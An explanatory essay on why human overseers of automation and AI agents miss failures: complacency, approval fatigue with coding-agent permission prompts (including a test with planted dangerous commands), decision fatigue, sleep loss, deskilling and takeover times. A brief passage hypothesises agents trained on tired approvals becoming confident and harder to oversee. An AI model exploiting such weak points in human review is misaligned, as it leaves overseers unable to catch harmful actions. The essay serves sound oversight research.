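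These averages imply that the person and machine together missed fewer malfunctions when the machine was less reliable. If the machine consistently catches 87.5% of malfunctions and the person catches a third of the rest, about 8% get through. The alternating machine catches only 72% on average, but the person catches 82% of the rest, so about 5% get through.

Parasuraman's team attributed the difference to *automation complacency*, meaning that people monitored the system less than its real failure rate warranted. Steady behaviour seemed to be enough to make people stop looking, even when failures were frequent. People whose automation consistently missed 7 of 16 malfunctions did not do significantly better than those whose automation consistently missed 2, although each of these subgroups had only a handful of members, so the experiment could have overlooked a moderate difference. Participants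 who neglected the gauges were also partly following instructions, because the researchers had told everyone to focus on steering and fuel while supervising the automation. These instructions can't explain the gap between the two groups, since both received them.

When monitoring was the only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or not. Evidently, people with other tasks had missed failures because they were looking elsewhere, not because they couldn't see them. Having only one task doesn't always prevent missed failures, though. When Robert Molloy and Parasuraman later put one failure into a half-hour session, fewer people doing complex monitoring tasks caught it near the end than near the beginning.

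In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people distribute their attention. Both affect experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't cure complacency. One reason is what they call *learned carelessness*, in which someone skips a check, nothing bad happens, and they become more likely to skip the next one. Suppose an AI agent takes a harmful action once in every 1,000. A person who stops checking altogether has about a 90% chance of getting through the next 100 actions without an accident, so for most people the experience will reinforce not checking.

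### Can it be rational to look away?

A person with several tasks must sometimes look away from each one. The engineering psychologist Neville Moray argued that nobody should call an operator complacent without working out how often an ideal operator would check the system. A missed failure alone is weak evidence of complacency, because even someone who checks at the best possible intervals will miss a few.

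*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this idea to data from earlier flight simulations. In the model, the best schedule for checking the gauges did not depend on how reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others. Complacency may not explain this, because their monitoring became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

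Whether a particular glance is worthwhile depends on its cost and on what it might prevent. Leaving aside the chance that the overseer looks and still misses the problem, a glance pays for itself when

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the system is failing at that moment, L is the loss from an unnoticed failure, and c is the cost of looking. If a glance takes ten cents' worth of working time and the probability is 1 in 10,000, looking is worthwhile only when a failure would cost more than $1,000. By this reckoning, an overseer can reasonably ignore an agent that might misfile an email, while a robot that might crush someone's hand deserves constant attention even if it almost never fails.

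An overseer who weighs the effort of checking against the risk of a failure may decide differently from everyone else, because the overseer makes the effort and someone else may suffer the harm. In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking away.

The overseer may also have little idea what p is. A system with a failure rate of 3 in 1,000 actions still has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 actions without a failure. So after 1,000 actions without a failure, an overseer can't confidently rule out that rate, which may be far too high if a failure could kill someone. The record is even weaker evidence if the developer has since updated the system or the user has given it a new kind of work. Looking away from a reliable system can be rational, but the argument for it is weakest where failures are rare and catastrophic, because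 experience is then a poor guide and mistakes do the most harm.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In factories and power stations, the people who watched automated equipment also had to take over when it failed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation can make this job harder while making it look easier. Designers regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the process, but operators are left with the tasks that designers couldn't work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that often includes the most difficult ones.

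Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore watch for unlikely faults, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual.

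Operators' skills also fade when the machine does the work. Before automation, operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no such preparation, and probably also faces an unusual fault. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

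Bainbridge overstated the half-hour limit, since people in Mackworth's experiment still caught most of the signals after that. But another of her ironies doesn't depend on how long attention lasts. A company installs a computer because the computer makes decisions faster and better than a person, then asks a person to check those decisions. The person can't follow each decision in real time, so they can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how far it can be trusted to check the results.

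Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which produce plans, messages and code faster than anyone can properly review them. They report that experienced software developers fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct if it passes its tests. This is roughly what one would expect from Bainbridge's argument. Their evidence about agents comes largely from people's own accounts and from studies of overreliance. It makes it plausible that the older findings apply to AI, but it doesn't confirm a vigilance decrement, which would require an experiment that tracked catches and false alarms through a long session.

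The vigilance decrement may well depend on how the overseer sees the agent's work. Mackworth's double jump lasted only a moment, and Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections don't decline when a signal stays in view. An error in a saved log also stays there until someone reads it. A person who watches an agent live and has to compare each fast-moving action with remembered instructions is closer to the conditions in which Parasuraman found that sensitivity fell.

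## Does reviewing one AI action after another wear people down?

When an agent must ask before it acts, the main danger is that its overseer approves requests without reading them. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an experiment on how often people do this with Claude Code, its agent for writing software and running commands on the user's computer.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers, supplied by a research vendor, who worked in an environment built for the purpose. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ever ran. In total, 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The blocking rate was about 17%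 when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers blocked fewer commands as the session went on, but most of the failure was there from the start. Five out of six people approved a dangerous command while they were still fresh. If the testers had kept up their early rate throughout, they would have blocked about 17% of the commands instead of 13.6%, so whatever wore them down during the session explains only a small part of the result.

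One possible reason is that the testers had nothing to lose, since the code wasn't theirs. A tester who wants to finish a paid task also has little reason to stop and study a command. Some may not have recognised the danger. Anthropic calls them professional testers, while a chart caption quoted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) calls them developers. Neither description shows how well they could read a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system). Like any catch rate, the result also doesn't distinguish testers who never read the command from those who read it, felt uneasy and clicked "approve" anyway.

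The decline itself is also open to doubt. Each tester saw one planted command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to make the swap. If the command appeared after a fixed time, the people who had already answered 50 prompts would be the fastest clickers, who might have blocked very little at any point.

Anthropic also gives no figure for how often the testers rejected harmless prompts. If they rejected 3% throughout, the formula in the previous section implies that their sensitivity, or ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones, dropped from about 0.9 to 0.2, which is close to guessing. If that rate instead fell from 3% to 0.5% over the session, their sensitivity stayed at 0.9 and they only became more reluctant to reject prompts.

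Anthropic published these results in an announcement that it was replacing most permission prompts with the automated reviewer, so it had a commercial interest in showing that people review prompts badly. That's no reason to think the counts are wrong, but the company chose what to measure and report.

### What users approve and what they reject

Anthropic's records of ordinary use fit the experiment's results. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a rate of 93% and said that so much clicking leads to approval fatigue. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because if one request in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer will still approve 99.9% of them. The 97% suggests inattention mainly because testers in the experiment approved many commands they should have rejected.

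Many users have arranged to skip some or all of the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Most of these rules were very broad. A typical one allows any command that starts with "python", which is practically the same as allowing every command, because a Python program can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission checks switched off.

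Someone who writes such a rule has made a decision about oversight, even if boredom with earlier prompts led to it. The decision may be reasonable if the agent is working in a sealed-off environment, but it can have the same result as a lapse of attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) classifies 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't contain enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but authorises whatever code is in that file. Even a rested, alert reviewer couldn't judge that request from the prompt, because the overseer lacks epistemic access.

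Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission prompts. People who were worn out, or who had stopped caring what the agent did, would presumably approve the plans too, so the problem seems to lie at least partly in the prompts. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent will do, and the user can compare that with what they wanted. A permission prompt shows one command out of dozens, often without the reason for it.

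Developers' own accounts support this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. The most common reason for stepping in, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Developers who carefully review an agent's code can still be careless about approving its actions. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, which was not significantly different from the 67% among other respondents.

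Users' responses to plans and prompts are hard to compare directly. Users often reject a plan just to get a better draft, which perhaps 39% of plans need, while few commands need improving. Plans also tend to come early in a task, when the user is fresher. To find out whether people read plans more carefully, researchers would have to plant a dangerous step in a plan and count how many users spot it.

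### Three explanations for the decline

"Approval fatigue" sounds like a diagnosis, but it is a name for a pattern that could have at least three causes.

Strictly, *fatigue* means that reading each request takes more effort as the session goes on. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and one called reading and approving each request "exhausting".

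*Habituation* is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring unchanged, as when people stop hearing a clock. Another of the practitioners described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely. Habituation could explain this even if the person wasn't tired.

The third possibility is a *learned expectation* that prompts are safe. Suppose someone starts with no idea how common dangerous prompts are and updates by Laplace's rule of succession. After *n* safe prompts, they will estimate the chance that the next one is dangerous at 1/(*n* + 2), which is 1 in 12 after ten prompts and 1 in 52 after fifty. As the estimate falls, careful reading seems less worthwhile.

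Each cause predicts a different response to the same treatment.

| Treatment | If the cause is fatigue | If it is habituation | If it is expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rest with no prompts | Helps | Helps in part | Changes little |
| A prompt that looks different each time | Changes little | Helps | Changes little |
| Finding one truly dangerous request | Changes little | Changes little | Helps |
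| Hard, unrelated work beforehand | Makes things worse | Changes little | Changes little |

Research on security warnings provides decent evidence for habituation. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed people for three weeks as they received permission warnings on their own phones. Participants heeded the warnings less and less, but the decline was much slower among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. Fatigue doesn't easily explain this difference, because a warning that changes appearance takes no less effort to read.

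Laboratory searches suggest that people miss more targets when they expect few. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among images of other objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

An experiment on AI agents also fits this, though loosely. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study. Dangerous requests were common in Yan's experiment rather than one-off, but the prompts were also far fewer and in plain language,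 and the actions were things like buying a $12 insurance policy. Any of these differences could have affected the rate.

Another of Yan's results suggests that the number of prompts isn't decisive. A separate group could set rules in advance, so they answered an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. They approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that reached them, compared with 40.3% among people who answered every prompt. The comparison was exploratory, and it was somewhat uneven because people with a strict rule against something never saw prompts about it. Still, if answering prompts simply wore people down, the group that answered fewer should have been more careful.

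Practitioners mostly blame familiarity for their own carelessness. Of the 107 who answered Salerno and colleagues' survey questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. About 48% believed they read requests carefully, and 20.6% approved them by default. Respondents probably overstated how careful they were. Their answers also don't show whether they became less careful through habituation or because they expected requests to be safe, since a familiar prompt is usually one that has always turned out to be safe.

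Hearing about accidents doesn't seem to correct the expectation. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about an accident doesn't cause carelessness, and heavy users may differ in ways the survey missed. But if awareness of the danger made people read more carefully, one would expect the developers who knew of a problem to skip close review less often than the others.

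An experiment could separate the effects of fatigue, habituation and expectation. Researchers would randomize when the dangerous command appears and randomly assign testers to receive a fifteen-minute break, a prompt that changes its appearance, or an early dangerous request that someone points out to them afterwards. They would also need to log how long each prompt stays open and how often testers reject harmless ones. For now, habituation and expectation look more likely than fatigue as the main causes of a decline over fifty prompts, because people who click "approve" without reading are no longer doing the work that was supposed to tire them.

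### Is self-control something people use up?

A famous theory holds that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. In 1998, Roy Baumeister and colleagues put chocolate and radishes in front of hungry students and told some of them to eat only the radishes. Those students then gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 minutes for students who had been free to eat the chocolate. Baumeister called the effect *ego depletion*. If the theory is right, an overseer who had spent the morning being patient with difficult customers would have less self-control after lunch to resist pressing "approve".

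Hundreds of studies seemed to show that exerting self-control leaves people with less of it for the next task. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, recall that their own pooled analysis of published experiments found an effect of *d* = 0.62, where *d* is the difference between the average scores of fresh and depleted participants, measured in standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen fresh participant would outperform a randomly chosen depleted one about 67% of the time. But small experiments are more likely to be published if their results are striking, and when another team corrected for this, the effect was close to zero.

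Hagger and Chatzisarantis then led a replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants, which found an effect size of *d* = 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15). Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objected to the task meant to deplete participants' self-control. In Baumeister's version, participants first built a habit of crossing out every letter "e" in a text, then had to resist that habit when the rules became more complicated. The replication used complicated rules without first building the habit, so its participants may have had little to resist.

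Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tried to meet such objections by letting specialists in the theory propose the tasks. Twenty laboratories used a crossing-out task followed by unsolvable puzzles. Another sixteen had people write a story, with or without difficult restrictions such as forbidden letters, and then answer questions where careful thinking helps. Among 3,531 participants the effect was *d* = 0.06, which means a fresh person would do better than a depleted one about 52% of the time. The data were four times as likely under no effect as under an effect of about 0.3.

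The argument continued after this. The team had excluded 30% of participants under rules fixed in advance, and when they included everyone, the effect was *d* = 0.08 and statistically significant. It also seemed larger among people who reported more fatigue. *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (Englert and Bertrams, 2021) denies that the test settles anything. The disagreement is largely about validity, because a task that doesn't draw on self-control can't show whether self-control runs out.

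A fall from blocking 17% of dangerous commands to blocking 5% is a shift of about 0.7 standard deviations. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but an effect of 0.08 standard deviations could explain very little of that fall. The assumption that willpower runs out with use is therefore a poor basis for scheduling overseers' shifts.

Defenders of ego depletion theory now think that people who keep exerting self-control start to conserve their energy rather than run out of it, according to Unsafe Science's *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, a first-person defence of the theory. The article compares this to tired muscles, which can still produce full force if the person is offered money. If so, an overseer who has reviewed many actions would still be able to review the next one properly, but would be less willing to. Depletion would then be hard to classify as either lost self-control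 or weakness of will, and a good enough reason to pay attention should overcome it.

### Judges and nurses

*Decision fatigue* is a narrower idea that doesn't depend on the theory of a limited resource. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, define it as a tendency to make less effortful decisions as the mental burden of earlier ones accumulates. People fear something similar will happen to someone who approves an agent's actions all day.

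The best-known evidence that repeated decisions wear people down comes from Israeli parole hearings. Columbia Business School's *How Extraneous Factors Impact Judicial Decisionmaking* summarises a study of more than 1,000 decisions by eight judges. The judges granted parole in 65% of cases just after a break. The rate then fell as the session went on, sometimes to zero, and returned to 65% after the next break. Refusing parole keeps things as they are, so it looked as though tired judges were choosing the easier option.

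But the order of the cases wasn't random. Priceonomics reports a reply by Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard, who argued that ordinary features of the hearings explain the pattern. For instance, prisoners without a lawyer tended to come last before a break, and they do worse at any time of day. Glöckner (2023) used a simulation to argue that, because favourable rulings take longer, a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will end each session with a run of refusals, even without getting tired. Some real effect may remain, but the drop from 65% to almost nothing probably overstates it by a lot.

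Telephone helplines offer a better test, because nobody plans the order of the calls. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019) examined about 4,000 calls to 150 Scottish nurses. The longer nurses had worked since their last break, the more likely they were to choose the most cautious option, sending the caller to another health professional the same day.

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, looked for decision fatigue in a Swedish service with 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. They fixed their analysis before they saw the data. One comparison used the early afternoon, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap. Nurses near the end of a shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while those who had just started had worked for about half an hour and taken four. Both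 groups answered the same stream of callers, and most nurses worked both shifts on different days, so which nurses were tired was close to random.

Decision fatigue should have led the tired nurses to fall back on their own most common rating for that type of complaint, or to rate cases as more urgent to be safe, but they did neither. In all four main tests, which also compared calls before and after breaks, the data were at least 22 times as likely if fatigue made no difference as if it did. The analysis gave a lot of weight to effects far larger than anyone expects, which makes "no difference" look better by comparison. It is therefore stronger evidence against a big effect than against a slight one, and the researchers don't rule out a weaker form of decision fatigue. In earlier data from the same service, the team had found something resembling decision fatigue when they simply compared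 times of day. But different patients call at different times, which may explain why some older studies found the effect.

The nurses' data count against the general belief that people's decisions get worse the more of them they make, but approval fatigue could still be real. A Swedish nurse takes about 21 calls in a shift, typically for six or seven minutes each, and every caller has a different problem. Someone approving an agent's commands may face a near-identical prompt every few seconds. If repetition and expectation are what wear people down, as seems likely, approvers should tire while nurses hold up well.

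### Sleep loss

The evidence on sleep is much firmer. Sterz and colleagues give severe sleep deprivation as one example of lost self-control. Lim and Dinges (2010), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables*, pooled 70 articles and found that a night or two without sleep greatly increased lapses in simple attention, by about 0.78 standard deviations. The effect on the accuracy of reasoning was small, about 0.13, and not statistically significant. A sleepless person watching a live system may therefore be more dangerous than one who has to approve each step, provided the approver reads what is on the screen.

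In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003) limited healthy adults to a fixed amount of sleep each night for two weeks. Those who had six hours or less got steadily worse, until they did as badly on some tests as people who had gone one or two nights without sleep. They were largely unaware of the decline, and their ratings of their own sleepiness levelled off while their performance kept falling. Employers therefore can't rely on overseers to report that they are unfit to work.

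Changing people's hours can also reduce real errors. In *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units*, Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues (2004) found that junior doctors made 36% more serious errors on a traditional schedule, which included shifts of 24 hours or more, than on a schedule without such shifts. In a larger trial that Landrigan and others published in 2020, doctors on shorter shifts made more errors, but they were also looking after more patients each, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for that. Sleep clearly matters to attention, but giving overseers more sleep may not reduce their errors if they also get more work.

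### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

People may oversee agents for years, much longer than a session or a shift. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues) reports a 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 full-time US workers. The survey defined "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity, and 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced it. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* reports that the rate was highest in marketing, at 26%. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, the people most at risk were using several tools or overseeing several agents, and some described mental fog, slow decisions and headaches.

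This is weak evidence that oversight harms anyone's judgement. The figure comes from one yes-or-no question that asked whether people had *ever* felt this way and named AI as the cause, so respondents had to judge what had made them tired. The link with errors and with wanting to quit is a correlation. Having too much work may lead people to use more AI, make more mistakes and want to leave. Respondents also reported less brain fry where AI took over routine tasks. Similarly, in Wu and colleagues' survey, half of the developers said both that agents reduced their workload and that at least five of ten supervision activities were very or extremely demanding.

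Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's point about fading skills to critical thinking, arguing that long use of agents erodes it too. People who understand less of what an agent does rely more on shortcuts, such as trusting fluent explanations, and then have even less reason to think for themselves. Newcomers may never acquire the skill.

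Mitchell and colleagues hypothesise a feedback loop that Bainbridge had no reason to consider. Developers may use approvals as a sign that an agent did well and train the next version accordingly. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the training will favour agents with those traits, which would be even harder to oversee.

Their paper argues a position and contains no new data. Some of the work it cites is only loosely relevant. For example, one study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Those people weren't overseeing anything, and the reduction may show only that they were thinking less about the essay at the time.

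The best evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after doctors there began using an AI tool that points out possible growths. In examinations *without* the tool, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The comparison wasn't randomised, and the patients or the workload may have changed. Still, the study measured a decline in experts' performance at their ordinary job within months.

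Losing skill is a different problem from losing self-control. A doctor who no longer recognises a growth lacks epistemic access, which practice without the tool might restore. A developer who could recognise dangerous commands but has got out of the habit of reading them has a problem with self-control, or perhaps motivation. "Degrades the overseer" covers both problems, but most of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns skill and critical thinking.

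People might adapt to overseeing agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They add that agents are changing too fast for anyone to settle into good habits. Their reply has some force, but there is already a little evidence of adaptation. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users let the agent run without approval more often than beginners did, but also interrupted it more often. The experienced users seem to have switched from approving each action to watching the agent as it works. Whether this makes them better overseers depends on whether they interrupt in time to prevent harm, which a count of interruptions can't show.

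## Can an overseer act in the time available?

An interruption prevents harm only if it comes early enough. When a system has to wait for approval, the overseer can in principle take as long as they like. When it keeps running while they watch, they have a *time budget*, which starts at the first usable sign of danger and ends at the last moment when intervening would still help. They can prevent the harm if

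T(notice) + T(understand) + T(decide) + T(act) < time budget

Suppose a factory robot's arm leaves its usual path two seconds before it will hit someone, and the robot takes half a second to halt after an employee presses the stop button. The employee then has 1.5 seconds to press it. If they take 0.4 seconds to notice the movement, 0.5 to realise what it means, 0.2 to decide and 0.6 to reach the button, they need 1.7 seconds, so the person in the arm's path gets hurt. Moving the button closer would let the employee reach it sooner, while a slower arm or better brakes would give them more time to act.

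The time available also depends on the overseer. An experienced operator may notice a problem earlier than a newcomer by hearing a change in the motor before the arm strays. An overseer who looks away loses the time that passes before they look back. The safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash looked up when there was almost no time left to act.

### Why the slowest responses matter most

If overseers take about two and a half seconds to respond on average, whether a five-second budget is enough depends on how long their slow responses take. Response times have a long tail of slow responses because people can respond much more slowly than average but not much faster. This table uses invented numbers and assumes that the times follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for data of this shape.

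| Group | Average response | Standard deviation | Miss a 5-second deadline | Miss a 10-second deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2.7 s | 0.7 s | 0.5% | Practically nobody |
| Uneven | 2.4 s | 1.5 s | 5.9% | 0.3% |

The uneven group is quicker on average but misses the five-second deadline more than ten times as often. If 1,000 drivers from this group had to take over each day, about 59 would be too late. A longer deadline helps people who are slow but not those who never respond, so if 2% of drivers were asleep, at least 2% would miss any deadline.

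Researchers have measured response times most often in cars that drive themselves until they need the driver to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the interval between a request to take over, or a danger on the road, and the driver's first intervention. The average across 520 results was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Each result is the average for a group of drivers, so the standard deviation measures how much groups differ and can't be used to work out how many individuals would miss a deadline.

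The 2.72 seconds is probably too optimistic for a driver surprised by an emergency. The studies left out people who never responded. Most tested the same drivers more than once, and drivers were about a second faster the second time. Holding a phone or tablet added about 1.3 seconds. Groups with slower averages also tended to vary more, so whatever slows the typical driver probably also lengthens the tail of very slow responses.

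In other ways, the average overstates how long people need. Drivers took longer to respond when they had more time, and the slowest group, which averaged 19.8 seconds, had a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues suggest that takeover times often reflect how soon drivers are motivated to act, as well as how soon they can. They say their results can't establish a safe time budget, because crashes depend on the extreme cases that averages leave out.

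### Crashing with eyes on the road

Unlike a driver who gets a takeover request, many overseers have to work out for themselves that they need to act. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, studied this in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes, then met an obstacle that the car would not avoid. In a group of 76 drivers from two of the experiments, 21 (28%) crashed while looking straight at the obstacle.

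Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed video of those 76 drivers. The car seemed to drive itself as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h, but a test driver was controlling it from the back seat. The researchers told the drivers to supervise continuously and to steer or brake whenever necessary. They also gave examples of things the system couldn't handle, including objects in the lane. Drivers who looked away too long or too often got reminders, and thirty of the 76 had to keep their hands on the wheel.

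The obstacle was either a garbage bag or an inflatable car. Drivers could first see it as they came over a crest, about 11 seconds before they would reach it. Roughly three seconds later, the car in front hid it. That car then suddenly changed lanes, revealing the obstacle about 60 metres, or three seconds, ahead. The automated car neither braked nor gave a warning.

About a third of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel didn't help, as nine of the 30 under that rule crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46. The crash rate was almost the same for the inflatable car as for the garbage bag, so drivers weren't simply deciding that the bag was safe to hit.

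The drivers had little time, but enough to avoid the obstacle. A car doing 70 km/h needs roughly 24 metres to stop if the driver brakes hard on a dry road, so anyone who braked within about 1.9 seconds of the obstacle's reappearance could have stopped in time. Most of the 55 drivers who avoided it steered round it instead. Drivers had also glimpsed the obstacle earlier. The typical driver visibly reacted to something about 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle, which left several seconds to prepare or at least slow down.

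Afterwards, the drivers rated how far they had trusted the car to handle the situation. Of the 46 who reported high trust, 21 crashed, while none of the other 30 did. Drivers with high and low trust showed surprise at about the same time, but those with low trust typically began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.1 seconds for those with high trust.

### Did the drivers lack self-control?

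Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers who crashed had not understood that they needed to act. In interviews after the drive, 95% of them said they had expected the car to respond, although the researchers had told them it might not, and 77% said they had realised too late, or not at all, that they needed to act. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, these drivers lacked epistemic access, because they knew there was an object in the road but not that they had to avoid it themselves.

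Pipkorn and colleagues suggest how this could delay a response. As a car approaches an object, the object's image expands on the driver's retina. A driver who is steering reacts when the image expands faster than expected. A driver who expects the car to brake will tolerate more expansion, because for a while the image looks the same as it would if the car were about to brake. This adds a term to the time-budget formula for the time the driver spends waiting to see whether the system will correct itself.

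The interviews are weaker evidence than they seem, because drivers gave their answers after they had crashed or avoided crashing. Those who froze may have found it easier to say they thought the car would brake. The trust ratings have the same problem. Among drivers who avoided the obstacle, those with high trust steered only slightly later than those with low trust, so much of the difference between high-trust and low-trust drivers comes from those who crashed. If some of them froze and later explained it to themselves as trust, the results could look much the same.

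In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues examined where the drivers had been looking before the obstacle appeared, so the outcome can't have influenced this evidence. Low attention to the road ahead during the previous 30 minutes was a warning sign, and 70% of the drivers who later crashed had shown it. Some may have been trying to watch and failing, which Sterz and colleagues would count as a loss of self-control. Others may have looked away because they trusted the car. Either way, a driver can be looking at the obstacle in the last few seconds and still be affected by earlier inattention.

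Victor and colleagues' explanation is still the most likely one for most of the crashes. Half an hour of faultless automated driving probably persuaded drivers more than an instruction received beforehand. *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021) reports similar reliance on automation in an American experiment with 96 drivers. When a slow vehicle suddenly came into view, several drivers left the braking to the cruise control. Drivers whose training had led them to expect more of the system took their hands off the wheel more often on public roads, but the training had no measurable effect on how quickly they responded to the emergency.

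Neither experiment rules out that a few drivers understood the danger in time and hesitated. In the Swedish experiments, nearly a quarter of those who crashed, only about five people, did not say that they had realised too late or not at all. The participants also worked for Volvo, so they may have trusted a Volvo more than other drivers would.

### What a warning changes

A clear warning would help to show whether drivers crash because they don't know they have to act or because they freeze. It should prevent most of the crashes if drivers just don't know, but many would probably still crash if they freeze.

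*The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) reports an experiment close to this test. Seventeen drivers used a car that was fully responsible for the driving, so they could do other things. Five or six seconds before the vehicle in front changed lane and revealed a zone of roadwork cones, the car signalled them to take over. All 17 took over and none hit a cone. They drove through the zone about as well as they did when they had been driving manually.

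If each of these drivers had had a 28% chance of crashing, the chance of all 17 getting through would have been only about 0.4%. So luck is an unlikely explanation, but the warning wasn't the only difference. The obstacle was a set of cones, the automation was a different kind, and each driver went through the zone three times. The experiment suggests that people can act promptly when they know it is their turn to act and have time to prepare. It doesn't show that the same warning would have saved all 21 drivers in the earlier group.

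UN Regulation 157 gives drivers a minimum time to take back control from cars that can drive themselves in their lane at up to 130 km/h on suitable roads. It came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations, 2020). According to the text from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), a car that needs its driver back must issue a *transition demand* and make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver doesn't take over, the car brings itself to a stop. It must wait at least ten seconds after the start of the demand before beginning this manoeuvre, unless the vehicle or the system has a severe failure.

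Ten seconds is several times the average takeover time, but the rule allows for drivers who take longer. The car has to keep driving in the meantime and is still responsible for avoiding collisions. It must also monitor whether the driver is available, using signs such as blinking and deliberate head movements. If it has detected fewer than two such signs in the last 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it has to issue a transition demand.

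This requires the car to detect problems far ahead. At 130 km/h it covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. Braking to a stop at the regulation's normal limit of 4 m/s² takes about another 160 metres. If there is a known point that the car can't drive past, it must therefore issue the demand more than half a kilometre before that point, in case nobody responds.

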